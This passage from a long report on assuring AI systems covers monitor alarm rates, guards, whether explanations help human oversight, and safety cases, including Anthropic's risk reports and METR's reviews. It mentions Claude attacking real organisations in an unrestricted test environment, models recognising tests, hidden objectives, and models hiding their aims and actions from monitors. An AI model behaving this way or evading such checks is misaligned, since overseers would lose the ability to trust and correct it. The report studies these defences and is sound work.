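*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

Raising *d* to 100% would help little, because it would add only ten real alarms and leave all the false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. By the 3/*p* rule, a team would need about 33,000 harmless uses without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is that low.

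One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some unwanted behaviours. Anthropic found certain behaviours of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored while assessing Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says all the alerts at the highest severity level of its monitoring system have been false alarms or come from artificial tests of the monitor.

A team can save work by sending the first monitor's alarms to a second one that takes more resources to run. If the second has the same two rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will pass on 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% will be real. It will examine only about 1% of all uses, but the pair will miss 19 harmful uses instead of 10. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because a security lecturer's sample attack can set off both monitors.

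What an alarm should do also depends on these figures. If each alarm blocks the request automatically, the first monitor alone will block 9,999 harmless uses in every million. If each alarm goes to a person for a five-minute review, the reviews will take 840 hours, and reviewers may start to dismiss alarms after seeing hundreds of false ones.

A lack of alarms also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's monitor raised no highest-severity alarms on Astra's 54,218 simulated tasks. If those tasks were representative, the 3/*p* rule puts the rate of such alarms below about one in 18,000 tasks. If the monitor catches only half of real cases, the behaviour itself could still occur in up to about one in 9,000. Developers usually have to estimate the detection rate from cases they planted, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

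### Guards that limit the damage

The checks described so far are meant to show whether the AI has gone wrong. A guard checks only whether a proposed action would break a stated safety rule. Bloomfield and Rushby build their approach around this idea. Conventional assurance aims to show that a component will behave safely in every circumstance, whereas a guard only has to check the circumstances that actually occur.

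One example is an unmanned aircraft, flown by an AI system, that is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is about to leave. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres a second, takes one second to respond and can slow by 4 metres a second every second, it travels 20 metres before it responds and another 50 before it stops. The guidance system must therefore take over at least 70 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and navigation error. The safety claim then depends on the navigation, the brakes and this calculation, and holds however badly the AI flies.

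If the AI heads for the boundary once in 100 flights and the guard fails to stop it once in 10,000 such attempts, the drone will escape once in a million flights. The team has to measure the guard's failure rate in the situations where the AI goes wrong. A guard tested only in calm weather might fail much more often if strong wind drives the AI off course.

Ordinary software can also restrict a language-model agent by limiting which files and networks it can reach. Anthropic's test environment lacked such limits when Claude attacked real organisations.

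Guards add complexity, which can create new hazards, and an unnecessary intervention can cause an accident or end a mission. The AI also has to plan around them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that correctly judges a manoeuvre to be safe but must choose a worse one, because the first would trigger its emergency brakes. Designers therefore have to develop the layers together, while keeping them different enough that one fault doesn't make them all fail.

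The same software can give early warning by checking less critical rules. For example, a rule might require cars to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car breaks this rule unusually often, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet breaks it unusually often, the design or the safety argument may be wrong. Such breaches should be far more common than collisions, so a team can measure their rate from much less driving. Engineers call these measures safety performance indicators.

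### When the guard has to see

The drone's guard needs only a position, which conventional equipment can supply, while a car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians. It can use simple physics to calculate whether the car has room to brake, but the result is useless if no system has detected the person in the road.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have lacked the same information.

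A simpler guard could use its own sensors and conventional software to brake for anything directly ahead. It would be easier to assure but would cover only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. The guard would also not stop a driverless taxi from blocking a fire engine. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which driverless taxis interfered with emergency crews.

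Better perception would let a guard react earlier and less abruptly, but better perception generally requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "unassuredly guarded" if its guard depends on AI. Their layered design limits the trust placed in each such guard by putting a simpler or different one behind it, and it uses conventional guards as the last layer where possible.

Two perception systems with different designs and training data will usually do better together than either does alone, but it is hard to show how much better. If each fails in one scene in 10,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one scene in 100 million. But some scenes are difficult for any system. If a tenth of the scenes that defeat the first also defeat the second, both will fail in one scene in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million by testing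 would take about 300 million scenes without a joint failure.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system's task. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares its route with cars and pedestrians needs AI to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a shuttle on a dedicated, isolated track would not need sophisticated AI perception, which makes a conventional guard feasible.

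## Whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

When no guard can tell whether an output is safe, a person often has to decide, like the analyst who must either forward a 90% forecast or question it. Developers add explanations partly to help people make these decisions. In most experiments on this, explanations made people feel better about a system or accept more of its advice, but did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad.

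### Liking, relying, and relying when the system is right

Much of the vocabulary comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. One can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but be too busy to switch it on.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

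Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Resolution is their term for how much trust changes when the system's ability changes. Suppose a forecasting model is right 95% of the time about missile tests and 55% of the time about coups, and makes equal numbers of both forecasts. An analyst who gives every forecast a 75% chance of being right is correct on average but can't tell which forecasts to question.

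An experiment can measure whether people like a system, whether they follow its advice, or whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers often measure liking or agreement and draw conclusions about good judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept any advice, good or bad, would have improved their accuracy.

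A little algebra shows how this happens. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person accepts a share *a* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. The person's accuracy is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, accuracy is 82%. If an explanation raises *a* to 0.95 and *b* to 0.7, the person agrees with the AI in 90% of cases instead of 82%, but accuracy stays the same. If it raises *a* and *b* by the same amount, accuracy goes up because this AI is right more often than wrong. An explanation can therefore improve results without helping anyone spot a mistake.

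People's reports of their own trust can be unreliable. *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017) distinguishes "hard" assurances, the structured evidence engineers use for certification, from "soft" assurances, features meant to affect a user's trust. It recommends judging soft assurances by what users do. In an experiment it cites, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match their reports.

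### Showing people how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Participants had a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and saw either how much each input added to the price or only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models gave the same price for almost all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

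In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at predicting its prices. They were also slightly more confident in it than people who had the eight-input model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it.

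The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see that figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people departed from its price.

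Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. To test this, they ran another experiment with 800 people and warned some of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who received it, there was no longer a significant difference between people who saw the workings and people who didn't. This supports the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it. The participants were also laypeople who were paid the same regardless of accuracy, and a surveyor might have noticed the bathrooms immediately.

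### More agreement but no more accuracy

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. The problem with all eight was that the AI was much more accurate than the people, and would have done better without them. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 87%.

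Their own experiments used examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions. Participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but not by always copying the AI.

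On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and the AI was 84% accurate. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had most influenced its answer. Each group had about 100 people, so these explanations are unlikely to have added more than a percentage point. Explanations also produced no significant gain over confidence alone on book reviews and logic questions. Better explanations, written by a person, didn't help significantly either.

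The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that people learned to ignore the AI.

Participants nevertheless liked the best explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen a feature that didn't measurably improve decisions.

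Explanations may add little even for experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The gain from adding the heat map, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant.

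### A diagnostic model with a planted bias

An assurance team needs to know what happens when a model is wrong in a consistent way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians some predictions from a reasonable model and some from a deliberately biased one. One bias was to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

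The Hospitalist reports that the researchers recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They randomly assigned 226 to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

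Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The model's predictions caused about eleven extra mistakes per 100 diagnoses. Explanations prevented perhaps two of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study was too small to measure the benefit precisely, so the true benefit could be somewhat larger. But nothing in the results suggests that a hospital could rely on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model.

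### What DARPA's user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in user experiments for DARPA's explainable-AI programme. Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, reported in a slide presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. He also reported that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

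Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the results for beer reviews and diagnoses. The slides give no effect sizes, so the strength of this finding is difficult to judge. The programme covered many tasks and types of explanation, and some of the explanations may have made the AI's errors as obvious as they were on book reviews.

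Oregon State University ran some of the programme's more detailed experiments. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points they predicted its next move, then saw the move and, in most groups, an explanation of it. One kind of explanation highlighted what the AI was attending to, and another charted the rewards it expected. Only people who saw both kinds described how the AI worked significantly better than people who saw neither. Nobody's predictions improved over the two-hour session.

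The researchers concluded that people needed a method for using explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured debriefing dating from the 1970s. Before watching the next part of the game, participants wrote down what they thought should happen. Afterwards they described what happened, explained why, and suggested what the AI should have done differently. In a later experiment, people who followed this procedure found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations but didn't follow the procedure.

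### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

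People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). They did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23), and neither adding explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to this second result.

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered far more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

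| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, human checks will become less useful as AI systems become better at the task than the people supervising them. More than 95% of the systems they studied left the final decision to a person, and very few assigned each part of the work in advance to whichever side did it better.

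These averages measure overall accuracy, while an assurance claim is usually about one kind of failure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the person makes some ordinary decisions worse. In the comparison with people alone, they also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the 0.64 may be too high.

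### Fluent answers from language models

Most of this evidence concerns classifiers, which give one answer that a person can accept or reject. A chatbot's reply may contain twenty claims, and a user may check only two of them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that overreliance on language models is harder to measure because they hold conversations, produce long text and have varied uses. It counts inappropriately delegating a decision as overreliance, as well as accepting a wrong answer.

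One way to test whether people trust the right outputs is to plant errors and see whether people repeat them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it appeared in the work participants handed in. Participants could have checked the answers with a search engine on the same screen.

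The early results resemble those for classifiers. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions correctly 67% of the time when the model was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in their answers when the model was wrong. People therefore made both mistakes that Lee and See describe, since a third of their answers were wrong even when the model was right. Inconsistencies in the model's explanation affected other measures of reliance, but not accuracy.

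*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, explanations from ChatGPT made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. In another, people who had an AI to help with medical questions checked facts significantly less and performed worse. Some users said a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

With AI agents, the number of actions to review is also a problem. Bansal's participants spent roughly 17 seconds on each review, and at that rate a person would need almost an hour to approve 200 actions by an agent. An action that looks harmless by itself can also be part of a harmful plan, so an explanation of each step may not be enough.

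### Making it cheap to check

An explanation is most likely to help if it lets someone check an answer faster than they could work it out. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze with an AI's help. Following a drawn route through a large maze is much faster than finding one. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for right answers also affected overreliance.

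This may be why highlighted words helped so little with beer reviews. To check whether the words represent the review fairly, a person has to read all of it, which is the original task. The analyst with the 90% forecast can check the explanation more easily if it links to the satellite picture of the vehicle tracks. If opening the picture takes one minute and assessing the evidence from scratch takes thirty, the analyst can check thirty forecasts in the time it would take to redo one.

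But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because following a route to the exit is enough to show that it works. For the forecast, the quick check covers only the evidence that the explanation cites. It could confirm that the vehicle tracks are real, but the forecast could still be wrong because the model ignored a report that the vehicles belonged to a road crew.

### Making people decide first

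People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs on 199 people. The designs were meant to make people think before accepting advice, and as a group they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that listens to its users may well remove them.

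Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a similar benefit in an experiment with 1,000 people who priced all twelve apartments before seeing the model. This time, those who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. But the researchers had not set out to test this, and other parts of the procedure had changed too. Dodge and colleagues also asked people to predict first, but this was one step in a longer procedure, so they can't say how much it contributed.

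A person who must answer before seeing the AI's answer does the whole task and then repeats part of it. An organisation that adopted AI to save its analysts' time would lose most of that saving. It could limit the loss by requiring a first answer only for high-stakes cases or for a random sample.

The answer a person gives before seeing the model's may also be less independent than it looks. In a pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's estimate. People who could see how the simple model worked began to give estimates close to the model's before seeing them, probably because they had learned its formula. Similarly, an analyst who has used the same system for a few months may be predicting the model's output instead of the event.

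### Saying where a system is weak

A system can come with a statement of where it does badly, such as "this model is right about only 55% of coups". This takes a few seconds to read and addresses resolution directly, because it gives people a reason to trust some outputs less than others. In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, some participants saw how accurate the AI was on each type of example. But people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews, perhaps because knowing that the AI is weak on an example doesn't help someone who has no better answer.

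Bansal and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried a design that showed arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Warnings about individual cases can work, as they did for the three-bathroom apartment. But the researchers wrote those warnings knowing which apartments were unusual. A deployed system would have to rely on an imperfect detector of unusual inputs.

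### Operators and engineers

An operator has seconds or minutes to judge one output, while an engineer may have weeks to judge a whole system, and a fault the engineer finds can be fixed in every copy. Experiments on operators therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations help engineers. In the apartment study, seeing the model's workings made users worse at catching the bathroom error, but the researchers had found the error by reading those same workings and designed an apartment to expose it.

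Other evidence on engineers and investigators is fairly encouraging. The students who saw snow highlighted behind the wolves were judging a classifier rather than deciding whether to accept one of its labels. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helps people search for backdoors by creating possible triggers and testing them. As of September 2020, a person using it identified poisoned classifiers better than the automated systems of the time did alone.

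Explanations can still mislead engineers. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to place too much trust in models they were considering for deployment.

If an assurance claim depends on operators catching errors, the team has to measure how often they do so, with the same people, workload and explanations as in real use. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. An operator who accepts every output may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking, and the team can find out which by planting wrong outputs in a training exercise. To support a claim that operators miss at most one wrong output in 20, the team needs to plant about 60 errors and have operators catch them all. Operators who know they are in an exercise will probably check more carefully than usual, so the planted errors should appear during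 what seems to be an ordinary shift, with a safeguard to stop anyone from acting on them.

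## Making the case that a system is fit to deploy

A test result, a heat map or a monitor's alarm rate supports only a narrow claim about a system. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the system needs an argument that combines such claims. An assurance case is that argument, written down so that others can look for flaws in it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning for why that fact supports the claim. The top claim is usually too broad to test, so the team divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. The team also lists the case's assumptions, such as the mix of inputs the system will receive.

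A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up, so the argument can fail even if the drone has no faults and the wind readings are accurate.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers record defeaters haphazardly, if at all. They list 16 things to write down, including who raised a defeater, which version of the system it applies to, what risk remains after a fix, and what should prompt the team to revisit it. They also recommend recording rejected defeaters, since a later change to the system may make one of them relevant. They have tried their template on two systems but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

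### A case for the aircraft classifier

One example is a system that labels aircraft in satellite images of airfields so that analysts can count heavy transports. Its operational design domain is cloudless daytime images from two named satellites, showing any of 40 listed aircraft types. The top claim is that the system will issue a wrong label for at most one image in 100.

The standard network in PNNL's study mislabelled about 8% of images, so this system has to send doubtful ones to an analyst instead of labelling them. A system that sent every image to an analyst would never issue a wrong label, so the team also needs to claim that the system is useful, for example that it labels at least 70% of images by itself.

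The team splits the 1% into allowances of 0.6% for ordinary images, 0.2% for images outside the domain and 0.2% for unfamiliar ground surfaces. It adds one subclaim about attackers and one about changes after deployment. All the figures here are invented.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images lead to wrong labels at most 0.6% of the time | Tests: five wrong labels in 1,800 images | The test set shows the same parked aircraft as the training set, on different days |
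| Images outside the domain add at most 0.2% | Input check: it caught all 30 such images in a trial | A new aircraft type produces the same activations as a familiar one |
| Unfamiliar surfaces add at most 0.2% | Explanations: heat maps drew attention to the tarmac, and 60 images on sand and snow then produced no wrong labels | The network also uses a cue nobody tested, such as the vehicles parked nearby |
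| No small pattern on the ground changes a label | Failure search: software looked for such patterns and found none | The pattern is of a kind the software can't search for |
| The team will notice if the error rate rises | Monitoring: analysts recheck 100 random images a week | They see the system's label first and tend to agree with it |

The team can check the allowance for ordinary images just by counting errors. Five errors in 1,800 images support an error rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. The team's records show that 2% of incoming images are outside the domain. The check caught 30 out of 30 such images, which by the 3/*p* rule supports a miss rate of at most 10%. Even if the system mislabels every image the check misses, those errors affect at most 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, of all incoming images.

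The allowance for surfaces shows how an explanation can help, though only by suggesting what to test, as with the snow behind the wolves. Suppose 4% of images come from airfields with surfaces that are rare in the training data. If the team didn't know how the network treats these images, it would have to allow for errors on all of them, and the total could reach 4.8%. The heat maps suggested that the network was using the tarmac, so the team retrained it and tested it on other surfaces. It made no errors on 60 images, which supports an error rate of at most 5% on those surfaces and reduces the allowance to 5% of 4%, or 0.2%.

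The monitoring allows for chance variation in the number of errors. At an error rate of 1%, analysts will find one error a week on average. If the team investigates whenever they find four or more in a week, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the true error rate triples, the team will take about three weeks on average to notice.

The team has 95% confidence in each of the three rates, but the top claim needs all three to be true, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To have 95% confidence in all three together, the team would need about 98.3% confidence in each, which would take 82 images on unfamiliar surfaces instead of 60, 41 images outside the domain instead of 30, and about 2,050 ordinary images. The shares of 2% and 4% are also estimates, and a new customer who photographs desert airfields could immediately make the 4% wrong.

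The team can easily deal with some of the defeaters by repeating the test with airfields that aren't in the training set and hiding the system's label from the analysts who recheck images. The hidden pattern is harder to deal with because the team can't list every pattern an attacker might use. Instead, the team could require an analyst to look at any image whose label would change a report's conclusion. That subclaim would then depend much less on the failure search and much more on whether analysts look carefully.

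The case applies only to one version of the network, since retraining may change every weight. Lee and colleagues point out that owners of AI systems often can't freeze the version, because the system depends on a language model that another company updates without notice. They list two more ways AI fits traditional safety cases badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and there is often no agreed right answer to test against. Teams then tend to argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces, which helps only if somebody has measured how well the old system performed.

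### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published a reusable argument for the part of an assurance case that relies on explanations. A team can use it to argue that a model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose. To support that claim, the team has to show that it uses the right explanation method, in the right format, and in the right context, which includes the time, setting and audience.

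Engineers can look for shortcuts in the aircraft system by comparing thousands of heat maps, but a single map centred on the aircraft won't help an analyst much with a doubtful image. The attributes that PNNL's readable models use would suit the analyst better because they are quick to check.

The pattern makes a team say who needs an explanation and what for, which many projects never do. But a team could satisfy every part of it with a method that doesn't work, by offering as evidence that analysts find the explanations clear. Explanations have often pleased people without improving their decisions, so the evidence should be a trial in which analysts catch planted errors. Faithfulness needs separate evidence, such as a test showing that the label changes when the number of visible engines is changed.

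### How much weight can understanding bear?

Bloomfield and Rushby would give very little weight to evidence about a network's workings. Claims of one failure in a billion rest on near-complete understanding of a system, which they consider infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples, so confidence has to come from the guards around the network. Engineers took a similar approach when they had to use commercial software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

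They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which seeks assurance for the AI component itself through careful training, testing and examination. They see a spectrum between the two, depending on how much a case relies on the AI itself behaving well. They report the criticism that work at the trustworthiness end often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed.

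The obvious reply is that most claims are far more modest than one in a billion. The aircraft case needs 1%, and it got some help from a partial and rather crude finding about tarmac. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that defenders never had complete understanding of ordinary software either. The useful distinction, on this view, is whether anyone can be held to account for the gaps. Dykstra sets six conditions:

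- The understanding has a stated scope and stated assumptions.
- Other people can inspect the evidence.
- A named person is responsible for it.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- Somebody can act on it.
- Somebody keeps it up to date.

Dykstra also proposes measuring "invalidation latency". For the aircraft system, this could be the time from when a change makes an assumption false to when the team stops relying on that assumption. That time would include the three weeks it takes to notice that the error rate has tripled.

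Bloomfield and Rushby have a good answer. At a failure rate of 1%, testing provides nearly all the evidence, and the team could have found the problem with tarmac by collecting more varied images. Partial understanding is most needed where testing can't provide enough evidence, at very low failure rates and against adversaries, but that is also where the parts left unexplained matter most.

They acknowledge that their own approach also reaches its limit when the guard itself needs machine learning, and they include explanations among the ways to reduce the trust placed in such a guard. A language model that gives advice or writes code often has no simple safe limit for a guard to enforce. When a model can recognise a test, even weak evidence from inside the model is useful, because that evidence can be wrong for different reasons from the test results.

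Barez and colleagues make that argument for looking inside, but they also ask whether understanding a model makes it safer, and warn of false confidence. A small calculation shows how the false confidence can arise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit with white-box tools finds 70% of the objectives that researchers plant. If the audit finds nothing, and it never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

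0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

If natural objectives are harder to find than planted ones, and the audit finds only 20% of them, the chance falls only to 8.2%. A team that used the 70% figure would estimate the chance at less than half that. The audit would still have helped, but the team would have wrongly applied a detection rate from one setting to another, and that kind of mistake should be recorded as a defeater.

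An internal finding can support the case for deployment if it comes with a measured miss rate or leads to a test that produces one. Otherwise, it's hard to see how a reviewer could quantify that support, and Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to build the case without the finding seems right.

### Risk reports for frontier models

The largest AI developers now publish two kinds of document that resemble assurance cases. A system card accompanies a model and describes how the developer tested it. In a risk report, the developer argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable.

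Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the clearest structure. It makes eight numbered claims about the risk that models act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown. Its four subclaims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training that these models received, and an alignment assessment. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

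A section on limitations lists what amount to defeaters. The models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Those capabilities may also jump suddenly with scale, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is an odd source of evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

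The wording of the claims makes them hard to combine. If "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 2%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that safeguards fail 40% of the time, multiplying the two gives a 0.8% chance of catastrophe by this route. But a model that can hide its aims from an alignment assessment may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If safeguards fail 90% of the time against such a model, the chance rises to 1.8%. The same defeater, that models recognise tests, weakens both claims.

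Evidence from inside the models bears mainly on that defeater. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In 2025 it also tried removing this awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the activations associated with it. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which gives some idea of how far off the test results might be.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first report and its second. It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests were no longer adequate for its models. It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Such a gap is an ordinary defeater that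 does not arise from the difficulty of understanding neural networks. An argument that relies on safeguards needs evidence that they are running.

### What outside assessors found, and what they can see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of these documents. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

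The review of the August report's misalignment section followed on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. An assurance case is supposed to make its conclusion follow from its argument, but if reviewers accept the conclusion and not the method, readers are relying partly on the reviewers' own judgement.

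On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much more access than before. The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its companion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions.

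The greater access came from an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess.

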